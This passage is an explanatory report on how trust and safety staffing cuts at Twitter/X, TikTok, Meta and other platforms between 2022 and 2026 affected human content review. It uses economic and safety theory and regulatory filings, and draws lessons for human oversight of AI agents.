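# What Trust and Safety Staffing Cuts Show About How Long Human Oversight Lasts

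## What human review is and what it means for it to last

Trust and safety is the part of an online company that writes and enforces its rules against harmful content and conduct. Much of its work is content moderation, which means finding posts, videos and accounts that break the rules and removing them or making them harder to see. On large platforms, software does most of the finding. Content moderators are the people who review part of what software and users flag and decide whether it breaks the rules.

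Human review means that a person examines a decision, product or action before or after it takes effect. Human oversight is review plus the power to stop, change or reverse what is reviewed. Companies promise oversight to reassure users and regulators, but they face pressure to cut it because staff cost money. Social media platforms promised oversight on a large scale and then, from 2022, laid off many of the staff who provided it. What happened after those layoffs is relevant to newer promises about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Developers often promise that a person will approve or check what an agent does.

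### One post, from flag to audit

Suppose a student in Manila uploads a photograph of a classmate with a mocking caption in Tagalog. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, spent two years discussing moderation with six online services, including Facebook and YouTube. Its report *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes the path such a post usually takes. Software first compares the upload with databases of known banned material, mainly images of child sexual abuse, and blocks any match. The photograph matches nothing, so it goes live within seconds.

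Next, a classifier, a program trained on earlier human decisions, estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. The post then stays up, comes down or goes to a person, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* by the Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews some of Meta's decisions. How often a person is involved depends heavily on the type of offence. In late 2022, according to figures cited by Ofcom, Pinterest made 99% of its spam removals by fully automated means, but only 3% of its self-harm removals. Mockery between teenagers is hard for a program to judge, so the classifier's estimate is inconclusive. Then the classmate reports the photograph, and it joins a queue, probably still visible to everyone.

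Meta ranks posts in the review queue by the likelihood of a violation, the speed of sharing and the severity of the possible harm, so that a dangerous post that is spreading fast does not wait behind thousands of trivial ones that were reported earlier. Meta acknowledges that its technology settles some user reports without human review.

This report does reach a person. Meta's *People behind our review teams* describes almost the same case, in which someone reports a Tagalog post in the middle of the night and the system sends it to a Tagalog speaker in the Philippines or in another time zone. That front-line moderator often works for an outsourcing firm, a contractor that employs moderators on behalf of a platform. The moderator opens the photograph in a review tool and applies written guidelines, which turn a general policy into instructions. *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success*,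 from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, gives examples that are quite mechanical. Moderators are told to delete a video if it shows bullying and the caption promotes it, and to delete and escalate a photograph if it shows a naked child.

Escalation means passing a hard or risky case from a machine or junior reviewer to someone with more skill or authority. Here the moderator cannot tell whether the caption is cruelty or a joke between friends. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example of a rule that requires this kind of context, and describes escalation to subject experts in the company's operations and policy teams. The policy staff at the final stage also wrote the rule, so they can decide the case and amend the guidelines for future ones. According to TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, the specialists often work directly for the platform and see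 tens or hundreds of cases, while front-line moderators see thousands.

The specialist removes the photograph and the student appeals. The second review often uses the same tools and sometimes the same team. TSPA's *User Appeals* notes that a second review that closely copies the first keeps decisions consistent but is likely to repeat the original mistake. One test in Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* is whether companies disclose that someone who had no part in the first decision reviews the appeal.

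Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversal rate is a poor estimate of how often moderation goes wrong, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. It also doesn't show how many of the reversals a person made.

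The last step is quality assurance, in which people other than the moderators who made the decisions check that the work meets a standard. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes two main methods. A colleague or a dedicated team can re-review a sample of past decisions, or the team can slip cases with known answers into the ordinary queue, which works only if moderators cannot tell them apart from real ones. Larger samples give better evidence but take more of reviewers' time. Meta commits in *Helping reviewers make the right calls* to auditing a sample "on a regular basis" but gives no sample size. Microsoft makes a similar promise of periodic checks in *Reviewer training*.

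Moderators are only some of the people in this chain. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* describes engineers who build the classifiers, reporting forms and review tools, and operations staff who handle training, quality checks, staffing levels and contractors. When Facebook first introduced its own teams to the public, in *Promoting Safety with Policy, Product and Operations* (2018), it stressed that each depends on the others.

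The engineers are the easiest to overlook. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit's volunteer moderators, found that the site's review queue was the only place they could reach posts that automatic filters had caught. The queue was therefore the main place where a person could notice the filters' mistakes. The study also found that changes to Reddit's interface could break the outside tools moderators relied on. So it seems a company could keep every moderator and still end up with much less review if it lost the engineers who maintain the queue.

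### Four forms of oversight

Moderation mixes several kinds of oversight that also exist in ordinary life, and each has a counterpart for AI agents.

| Form | Everyday example | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | A pharmacist checks a prescription before handing over the medicine | The agent asks a person's permission before deleting a folder (an approval prompt) |
| Checking a sample afterwards | A tax office accepts every return, then audits a few hundred | An engineer reads fifty of last week's five thousand finished tasks |
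| Appeal | A driver contests a parking fine | A customer whose refund an agent refused asks for a person to reconsider |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | A driving instructor watches the road with a foot near a second brake | An operator follows the agent's actions as they happen and can shut it down |

Approval beforehand prevents the most harm, but it takes the most work because someone must look at every case, and everyone else must wait. Ofcom found it rare among platforms. Its two examples of services that screened everything before publication were the children's app Lego Life and the pornography site Pornhub. Checking a sample takes far less work and can expose a pattern of errors, but it doesn't help people whose cases weren't selected. Appeals take little work when few people use them, and they rely on the injured person knowing that a decision was made. The success of live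 monitoring depends heavily on the reviewer's attention and on how fast the damage happens.

People disagree about which of these deserves the money. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue against having a person review every contested moderation decision. They expect that overworked moderators would mostly rubber-stamp the software's decisions, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid staff who study representative samples and use them to correct the system, though users who could lose a whole account would generally get a personal hearing. Their argument about quality is persuasive, but a sampling team is easy to shrink quietly because no user is waiting for its answer.

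### Three tests of durability

Human oversight is durable if it passes three tests when it becomes costly: it keeps its staff, its capacity keeps pace with the volume of work, and it keeps its power to stop things.

The first question is whether the people are still there, including the specialists, policy staff and engineers. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a Guardian account from one Meta employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that the company had disbanded them. A moderator in that position can still escalate a case, but nobody picks it up.

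The second test is whether capacity has kept pace with volume. Review capacity is the number of cases reviewers can examine properly in a given time, and coverage is the share of relevant cases that a person actually examines. If no case gets two reviews and there is enough work to fill the day, then roughly:

coverage = (reviewers × cases each can examine properly per day) ÷ relevant cases per day

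The third test is whether reviewers can still stop things when they decide to, for example by taking down a post, keeping a product in the factory or halting an agent.

An invented online marketplace shows how a company can pass the first of these tests and fail the other two. In 2022 it employs 200 reviewers, each of whom can properly examine 150 suspicious listings a day, at a little over three minutes per listing. Its software flags 30,000 listings a day, so coverage is 100%, and a flagged listing stays hidden until a reviewer clears it. Three years later the marketplace truthfully tells the press that it still has 200 reviewers, but the software now flags 120,000 listings a day. Either coverage has dropped to 25%, or each listing gets 48 seconds. Managers, tired of complaints from sellers, have also decided that flagged listings will stay on sale and that reviewers may only recommend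 removal to the sales department.

A company can also employ fewer reviewers and keep its coverage if better software leaves fewer cases that need a person. Ofcom notes that extra moderators may bring diminishing returns once a good ranking system puts the worst posts first. A fall in headcount therefore shows little by itself, but it is a reason to ask how many cases need review and what powers the reviewers have.

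The tests also do not show that oversight was adequate to begin with. During the 2022 layoffs, Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that Twitter had too few trust and safety staff even before the cuts.

### What kind of promise it is

How long oversight lasts presumably depends in part on who can object when it ends. A public statement binds a company least, because the company can replace it with a different one the following year. When KQED asked Meta how the layoffs had affected its safety teams, Meta declined to give numbers and replied that it still had "over 40,000 people devoted to safety and security efforts". That reply is relevant only to the first test, and only loosely, since the total covers far more than moderators. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderators at 15,000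 in 2024.

An internal policy, such as a rule that every case involving a child goes to a specialist, has more effect on daily work. Managers can usually change it without telling anyone outside the company, and platforms often don't publish their detailed guidelines. A contract between a platform and an outsourcing firm can set precise turnaround times and quality scores. But usually only the two parties can enforce it, and the platform, which is under pressure to save money, can let it lapse.

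A regulator's order binds one named company, typically after something has gone wrong. It can require a set number of staff or forbid a product until the checks are in place, and the company needs the consent of the regulator or a court to get out of it. A statute binds everyone it covers until lawmakers change it.

Even a statute may require less human review than it seems to. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), in the Council of the EU's text, obliges platforms to reverse a decision when a complaint shows it to be unfounded. It also obliges them to have qualified staff supervise complaint decisions, which may not be made "solely on the basis of automated means". Griffin and Stallman read this as requiring people to supervise the complaints system. On that reading, a platform could comply even if no person ever saw a given complaint. Under Article 21, users can take a dispute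 to an independent settlement body, but its decision does not bind the platform. Article 42, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 42 DSA*, makes the largest platforms publish the human resources they devote to moderation in each language, which makes cuts easier to see. None of the three articles sets a minimum number of moderators or a minimum level of coverage.

### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

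The DSA entered into force in November 2022, according to European Sources Online, as mass layoffs in Silicon Valley were cutting into trust and safety teams. More cuts followed in 2023, when the European Commission designated the first platforms subject to the act's strictest duties. In February 2024 the act began to apply to all online intermediaries in the EU, and by 2025 the new settlement bodies were overturning decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In 2026 the EFF concluded that automated moderation, which many platforms had rushed to adopt early in the pandemic, had become a permanent part of how they govern speech. That November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) described dismissed moderators fighting back, and Harrison Dupré reported Meta employees' complaints that AI was replacing human reviewers and doing the job badly, which Meta disputed.

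## Theory: why review staff are an easy cut

A company that dismisses a hundred reviewers knows within weeks how much money it has saved, but nobody knows what those reviewers would have caught. Economists and safety researchers studied this imbalance long before platforms employed moderators, and their models may explain why a competent company that means its users no harm might still cut reviewers before other staff. The models are about schools, ferries and power stations, so applying them to content moderation takes some inference.

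### Effort moves to what managers can count

If a platform pays its moderators a bonus for every case they close, they will close more cases and probably read each one less carefully, because careful reading is harder to measure than the number of cases closed.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled jobs with this problem. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

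In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker splits effort among several tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus based on an imperfect measure of performance. If two tasks are equally tiring and the bonus counts only one, the worker moves all effort to that one. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the uncounted task is essential, the best contract has no bonus. The employer still gets some work for the fixed wage because they assume that people willingly do a certain amount and will divide it as the employer asks.

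When the tasks are less interchangeable, a bonus for the counted task is worth paying only if

B₁ > B₂ × d

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the counted and uncounted tasks, and d is the uncounted effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of counted effort. If moderators give up half a unit of care for each unit of speed, and care is worth three times as much as speed, the platform should pay nothing for speed. But d would be negative if practice at fast review made careful review easier, and a bonus for speed would then improve both.

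This theory is about effort and doesn't mention layoffs, but the same logic seems to apply to executives. An executive whose targets are growth and cost per user has a reason to move money from harm prevention, which has no agreed measure, to something that has one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to put hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs with weaker incentives and a lighter workload. They concede that this isn't always possible, and a moderator can't hand the careful part of a decision to a colleague. A platform can, however, put its specialists and quality-assurance staff in a separate department, on fixed salaries and without quotas. Review then has its own line in the budget, which makes its cost easier to see than its benefit. Holmstrom and Milgrom do not discuss this side effect.

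### Drift towards the safety boundary

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, was more interested in how safety declines without anyone deciding to reduce it than in deliberate decisions about bonuses and budgets.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as movement within three boundaries. The company goes broke beyond the first, the workload is unbearable beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary. People also vary what they do from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. They are therefore always trying small shortcuts, and can keep the ones that seem to work.

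Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so that one mistake does not cause an accident. Rasmussen argues that these layers also hide the drift. When one fails, nothing visible happens because the others still hold, and under cost pressure all of them tend to decay. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, the ship carried too many passengers, and managers under time pressure had sent it to a port where the crew changed its docking procedure. The people responsible worked in different departments and organisations, each trying to save money or time, and none could see how these decisions combined.

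Something similar could happen on a platform. The head of engineering delays work on a classifier because moderators will catch what it misses. The head of operations cuts moderators because the classifier keeps improving. Each decision is reasonable if the other layer stays as it was. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, likewise treats human oversight of AI systems as one layer within the kind of risk-management system Rasmussen described, since oversight cannot address every risk.

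Rasmussen doubted that adding safety margins or running safety campaigns would work for long, because people tend to use up any extra margin and a campaign works only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it. For human review, that might mean tracking what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends, such as how often reviewers escalate cases and how good their decisions are when they override the software. That paper uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like control but no longer provide it.

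The weakness of Rasmussen's model is that its evidence comes largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such investigations leave out companies that drifted for decades without an accident and companies that noticed the drift and stopped it. The model therefore explains how protection decays better than it predicts how often this happens.

### When a company bears only part of the harm

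Unlike these two models, the economics of liability offers a way, at least in principle, to work out how much review a company should pay for. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School developed much of it.

*Liability for Accidents*, a survey by Shavell (2005), gives the basic version. A company spends x on precautions, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes faces the same total, so it chooses the right amount of precaution out of self-interest.

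Real companies often pay for less. In an earlier paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the company minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that anyone sues and y is the company's assets. The company now counts only the part of the harm that it expects to pay for, and so takes too little care. Shavell notes that lawsuits are less likely when harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. Much of the harm on social media is like that. The teenager mocked in a Tagalog caption is unlikely to sue anyone.

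For a company deciding whether to keep a team of reviewers, this becomes a simple rule. It keeps them if:

yearly cost of reviewers < (fall in yearly chance of failure) × (loss) × (share of the loss the company bears)

The share should include lost customers and advertisers as well as damages.

A hypothetical company's reviewers cost $6 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 4% to 2%. They prevent $10 million of expected loss a year, so society gains by keeping them. But if the company bears only half of any loss, they are worth $5 million a year to it, and it saves a net $1 million a year by cutting them. A $100 million fine for such a loss would add $2 million (2% of $100 million) to their yearly value to the company, bringing it to $7 million, and the company would keep them.

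A fine gives the company more reason to keep its reviewers only if the fine is likely to be imposed and the company can pay it. If the regulator detects only half of all failures, the fine adds $1 million to the reviewers' value, which only brings it level with their cost. If the company has only $250 million and so bears half the loss, the fine adds nothing, because a failure would already take all the money it could use to pay. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

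Compulsory insurance could help such a company, provided the insurer can see how careful it is and sets the premium accordingly. Otherwise insurance may make things worse, because the company no longer risks its own money. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. It spends less on safety inspections and staff training because its premium stays the same. An insurer would probably find the quality of moderation at least as hard to judge as the utility's precautions.

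Whether the company keeps its reviewers also depends on the liability rule. The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose courts required reviewers, and the company expected to pay half of any loss if it went without them. Its expected liability without reviewers would be $10 million a year (4% of $250 million). It could avoid all of that by spending $6 million on reviewers, so it would keep them even without a fine. But a court can enforce only the care it can observe. Shavell's survey gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. It is similarly hard to observe whether a moderator read a post or clicked past it, so a company might satisfy the court with reviewers who don't have time to read the posts.

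Shavell also considers having a regulator set the level of precaution directly. A regulator who doesn't know each company's risk has to apply one standard to all of them, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. He finds that regulation and liability work best together when liability still gives companies some incentive to take care.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this reasoning to AI agents. Computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, but the cost of having a person check the results depends on human time and falls much less. As the gap grows, it becomes "privately rational" for a company to deploy agents whose work nobody has verified, because the company keeps the gains and others bear much of the risk. Like Shavell, they propose making companies liable for more of the harm. Their argument is theoretical,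 and they do not measure how many companies have reached that point.

### Why experience corrects the mistake slowly

When failures are rare, a company that cut too deeply could take a very long time to notice and rehire. In the example, the chance of getting through three years without a failure is 94% with the reviewers (0.98³) and 88% without them (0.96³). Most companies that made the cut would go three years without a failure and save $18 million.

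Those quiet years are very weak evidence that the cut was safe. Suppose a manager starts out thinking it equally likely that the cut left the risk of a failure at 2% a year or doubled it to 4%. The manager should be only 52% confident that the cut was harmless after three years without a failure, and only 55% confident after ten. A real manager might well draw a stronger conclusion and propose another cut.

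A failure is more informative. If one happened in the first year, the manager should be 67% confident that the cut had raised the risk, but could still plausibly attribute the failure to bad luck.

If a platform dismisses its spam team and spam doubles within a week, users complain and the platform fixes it. Experience should therefore protect staff who prevent frequent, visible problems much better than staff who prevent rare disasters.

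AI may make the problem worse. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that people's ability to oversee an AI system can't be seen in the system's output and decays when the system works well. A reviewer who almost never sees an error gets little practice at catching one, and an outsider who looks only at the results can't tell whether the reviewer could still do so. Bauer, who works at a compliance firm, thinks a company can prove this ability only by promising to pay if things go wrong, but notes that it is unclear how large a promise courts would enforce.

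Waiting for accidents is also a poor way to learn when the technology keeps changing. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) argues that, in industry generally, responses to past accidents are no longer an adequate basis for managing risk when hazards change frequently. A platform may have already replaced a classifier by the time it learns what that classifier misses.

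### Other explanations for the same cuts

None of this shows that any particular layoff was a mistake, because the cost rule sometimes favours cutting reviewers. If the reviewers in the example reduced the chance of failure only from 4% to 3%, they would prevent $5 million of expected loss at a cost of $6 million, and even a company that bore all the harm should let them go.

Overstaffing is the simplest rival explanation. A company that hired quickly in good years may have more reviewers than it needs, just as it may have too many recruiters or salespeople.

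Software may also have taken over the work. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to automate any work that people can reduce to a metric, however prestigious. In content moderation, the easiest tasks to automate would be those with clear answers and many past decisions to learn from, such as the spam removals that Pinterest had already automated.

A company may also cut review staff because it has changed its mind about what it should moderate. A new owner, for example, might want to leave more speech up and so need fewer people to enforce the rules. Critics who count the additional posts as harm are then assuming that the old rules were right, which is the point in dispute.

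These explanations lead to different expectations about who loses their job first and what happens afterwards:

| Explanation | Who goes first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The company bears little of the harm | Staff who prevent rare failures, or who protect people unlikely to sue or leave; staff who check other reviewers' work | Little visible change at first, then more serious failures; rehiring after a fine or scandal |
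| Overstaffing | Recent hires and duplicate posts, at about the same rate as in other departments | Coverage and error rates hold steady, and the company doesn't need to rehire |
| Better automation | Front-line moderators doing work at which software has matched them; specialists and quality-assurance staff stay | Error rates hold steady or fall, including in rare and serious cases |
| A changed view of what to moderate | Policy staff and moderators for the abandoned rules; child-safety and fraud teams stay | More of the newly permitted content, but no increase in content that still breaks the rules |

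Real layoffs are unlikely to fit these predictions neatly, because a company may have several motives at once, and one can lead to another. For instance, a shorter rulebook costs less to enforce, so a company short of money may become more receptive to arguments for free speech.

Automation is especially hard to separate from cost as a reason for cutting reviewers. Suppose software could replace the reviewers in the example and save $4 million a year, but would raise the chance of failure from 2% to 3%. The extra risk would cost society $5 million a year, more than the switch saves. A company that bears half the loss would face only $2.5 million of that cost, so it would make the switch. Its managers could sincerely say the software was good enough, because the company would come out ahead. Testing the software on rare, serious cases before the reviewers left would provide better evidence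 than the managers' judgment.

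## Staff counts: what was cut between 2022 and 2026

Telling these explanations apart requires separate figures for each kind of safety worker, but companies that announce layoffs seldom give more than a total. The best breakdown available is for Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X. An Australian regulator legally required the company to report how many people it had in each job before and after the sale.

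### Twitter before and after the sale

In June 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent the company a legal notice about online hate. Among other things, the notice asked for staff numbers on the day before Musk took over and seven months later. The company's answers appear in eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024):

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
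|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Moderators on the company's own payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X cut its safety engineers most and its contract moderators least. It kept only one in five of the engineers, but nearly nine in ten of the contractors who review posts. If better software had made reviewers unnecessary, one would expect X to have fewer reviewers and about as many engineers to run the software.

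Overstaffing is a somewhat better explanation. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the company had gone from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500, a cut of roughly 80%. The safety engineers and public policy staff lost about the same share as everyone else, so Musk may not have singled out safety work. The cuts were to the company's own employees, and most moderators worked for other companies. The cuts could still have done harm, since a company can have too many employees overall and still need more than 55 safety engineers.

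These figures also have problems. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X received two extensions and still gave several answers that were wrong, irrelevant or significantly incomplete. X corrected some after the deadline, and eSafety formally notified it that it had failed to comply.

The rows are also hard to combine. If the trust and safety total includes all the moderators, the number of other staff in that total fell from 1,342 to 493, a cut of 63%. But X reported 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region before the sale, contractors included, and 2,014 contract moderators in the same region. Both figures can't be right unless X left most moderators out of the 111. The change within each row is therefore safer to rely on than any figure that combines rows.

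The notice also covered Musk's promise of a content moderation council. On the day of the takeover, he tweeted that Twitter would form a council with diverse viewpoints and would not make major content decisions or reinstate accounts before it met. Four weeks later the company announced that it was reinstating banned accounts. By the end of May 2023 it had restored 6,103, which eSafety understands to be the Australian accounts alone. X said it had assessed the risk of each account but had put none under extra scrutiny afterwards. In December 2022 the company disbanded Twitter's existing outside Trust and Safety Council, and it told eSafety that it had not replaced it with another advisory body.

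### Layoffs at other companies

Figures for the other companies that cut safety staff in the same months come mostly from journalists and former employees, because no regulator obtained a similar breakdown from them. CNBC found in US labour filings that Meta had cut more than 100 jobs related to trust, integrity and responsibility, and at least 16 in Instagram's well-being group. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against disinformation and online abuse, reportedly lost at least a third of its staff. Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, laid off about 400 people in March 2023, some of whom worked in trust and safety.

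Microsoft's ethics and society team, which advised product designers on the risks of AI, had about 30 people in 2020. Platformer reported that Microsoft cut the team to about seven in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company.

The effect of these losses on review is hard to judge. A hundred jobs is a tiny fraction of Meta's 40,000 safety and security staff, but it could be most of a specialist team. Postings on the jobs site Indeed with "trust and safety" in the title fell by about 70% between January 2022 and January 2023. That drop is consistent with the layoffs but inconclusive, because technology companies were hiring fewer people of almost every kind at the time.

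### TikTok's moderators in the EU

Since 2023 the Digital Services Act has produced a more regular series. Its staffing reports, which are due from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must appear at least every six months, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. TikTok's filings show the largest change:

| Period | Moderators for the EU | Monthly EU users | Moderators per million users |
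|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6,287 | 135.9 million | 46 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | 150 million | 42 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 178.3 million | 21 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 20 |

The late-2023 staff count comes from TikTok's own report, and the latest figures come from Social Media Today, a trade news site. Over the whole period, TikTok cut its moderators by 41% while its users grew by 39%, so the number of moderators per user fell by more than half. TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026, but not enough to keep up with its growth in users.

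Earlier, in the first half of 2024, TikTok's moderator total rose by 67, and its press announcement *Digital Services Act* (2024) described "more than 6,000 people" as consistent with earlier periods. But Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, found that English-language moderators had dropped from 2,334 to 1,498 and German ones from 837 to 597. Moderators with no assigned language had increased from 413 to 1,508, but they check things like photos and profiles, so they are not much use for deciding whether a German caption is a threat or a joke. If TikTok still included them in the total, as it had six months before, the number of language moderators fell from 5,874 to 4,846.

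The following year's announcement, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), gave an accuracy rate of 99.2% and did not mention how many moderators there were.

The Commission knew that TikTok was changing its moderation. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, Virkkunen (2025) said that the Commission was monitoring TikTok closely and that large platforms should put enough resources into moderation, even though the act sets no minimum. By the end of 2025, TikTok was down to 3,674 moderators.

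Better software may have kept coverage from falling as far, and TikTok's removal figures give this some support. In the last three months of 2023, TikTok removed 12.8 million items under its community guidelines. Software removed about half of them, leaving about 6.5 million for moderators, or about 2.2 million a month. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically, leaving about 1 million a month for moderators. On those figures, human removals fell slightly more than staff did, and the average moderator removed fewer items in 2026 than in 2023.

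One reason to be cautious about this is that TikTok may have changed what it counts. It reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025 and, according to Social Media Today, about 112 million for the second half. Its users are unlikely to have broken the rules four times as often, and the EU's standard reporting templates took effect in July 2025.

Removals are also a poor measure of how many cases need a person. A platform could report fewer human removals because fewer posts needed a moderator's judgment or because it stopped sending doubtful posts to moderators. Telling these apart requires knowing how many posts the software was unsure about and what happened to them, which a count of removals doesn't include.

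### X's front line shrank later

The Australian figures end in May 2023, when X had 2,356 moderators worldwide, including contractors. X's first EU report, in November 2023, listed 2,294. A later report, covering April to September, apparently of 2024, listed 1,275, and X noted that these moderators worked on cases from around the world. By the second half of 2025 the number was 1,059, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (roughly, "a glossy picture of transparency"), a 2026 government study by Denmark's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

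If X counted moderators the same way throughout, it cut them by 13% in the first seven months after the sale and by another 55% over the next two and a half years. The contractors who kept their jobs in the first round were therefore not safe for long. Anyone who looked only at data up to mid-2023 would have concluded that Musk had largely spared front-line moderators.

X's EU users also fell, from just over 76 million in the first half of 2025 to 64.8 million in the second, Social Media Today reported. Some of the later reduction in moderators may reflect this smaller user base. But X had already lost close to half of its moderators by the time of the 1,275 figure.

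Moderators per user is more likely to mislead for X than for TikTok, because X's moderator count is worldwide while TikTok's includes only people assigned to the EU. Dividing by EU users gives X about 16 moderators per million in late 2025, compared with TikTok's 21. Dividing X's count by the 550 million monthly users it claimed worldwide in May 2026, according to Social Media Today, gives about two per million.

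### Who can read the post

Moderators can judge a caption only in a language they understand, so a platform can have many moderators in total and almost none for some countries. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati compared eight social media platforms and found that none had moderators for all 24 official EU languages, with X covering nine. Meta reported 2,961 Spanish speakers and 1,923 Portuguese speakers for Facebook and Instagram together, but three Estonian speakers, two Latvian and one Maltese. Many of the Spanish and Portuguese speakers presumably also handle posts from Latin America.

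Two people working 40 hours each can cover at most 80 of the 168 hours in a week, so a staff as small as Meta's for Latvian leaves hours when nobody is at work. A Latvian post that someone reports on Saturday night may have to wait, or be reviewed by software or by a person reading a translation.

For Danish, the study also followed changes over two years:

| Platform | Danish-speaking moderators, late 2023 | Late 2025 | Per million Danish users, late 2025 |
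|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 15 | 56 | 21 |
| TikTok | 27 | 11 | 7 |
| Facebook and Instagram (shared) | 25 | 25 | 6 |
| YouTube | 18 | 24 | 3 |
| Pinterest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Not every platform cut staff. The combined number of Danish-speaking moderators rose from 86 to 116, but without Snapchat it fell from 71 to 60. The study's main concern is TikTok, because people aged 8 to 17 account for an estimated 43% of the time Danes spend on it. They also account for 39% of the time on Snapchat, yet Snapchat more than tripled its Danish-speaking staff, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't push every company to the same decision.

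### What counts as a moderator

None of these filings sets a minimum number of hours a person must work to be counted as a moderator. The Danish study notes that someone who moderates a few hours a month can count the same as someone who does it full time, and few companies say which kind of moderator they are counting. A company could therefore halve its moderators' hours and report the same headcount.

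Adding up moderators by language can overstate the total, because companies can count a person who speaks three languages under all three. This made little difference for TikTok in late 2023, when its language figures added up to 5,950, only 76 more than its number of language moderators. For X in late 2025, the Danish tables list 1,088 English speakers but only 1,059 moderators in total, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong or measure something else.

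Definitions also change. Since July 2025, a common standard has required platforms to count moderators towards a language only if they speak it at upper-intermediate level or above. Stricter counting could explain part of TikTok's drop from 27 to 11 Danish speakers, but it is less likely to explain the fall in TikTok's overall total. Meta also revised an old figure after the Danish centre published its first study in 2024, raising its number of Danish-speaking moderators for late 2023 from 6 to 25.

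The choice of category affects the count even more, and a company under criticism will prefer the category that gives the larger number. Meta's filing for late 2025 lists 7,704 moderators for EU languages, far below the worldwide safety total the company gave the press in 2022. In a single report, TikTok listed 6,287 moderators for the EU and claimed more than 40,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide.

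Headcounts are a poor measure of skill. X, unusually, published how long its moderators had been in their current role, and 422 of them, about a third, had been there for less than a year. (The figures in X's table add up to 1,329, although X gave the total as 1,275.) A new moderator can delete obvious spam as well as a veteran can, but is probably worse at recognising an unfamiliar slur or a new type of scam.

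The EU filings also don't show whether anyone can act on a hard case once a moderator escalates it. TikTok's count leaves out the people who develop its moderation policies, and the act requires figures only for moderation teams, so a platform could dismiss most of its safety engineers without changing the number it reports. If such filings had been the only public source on Twitter in the months after the sale, they would have shown a 13% fall in moderators and nothing about the 224 engineers.

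## Contracts, court records and interviews: how outsourced moderation works

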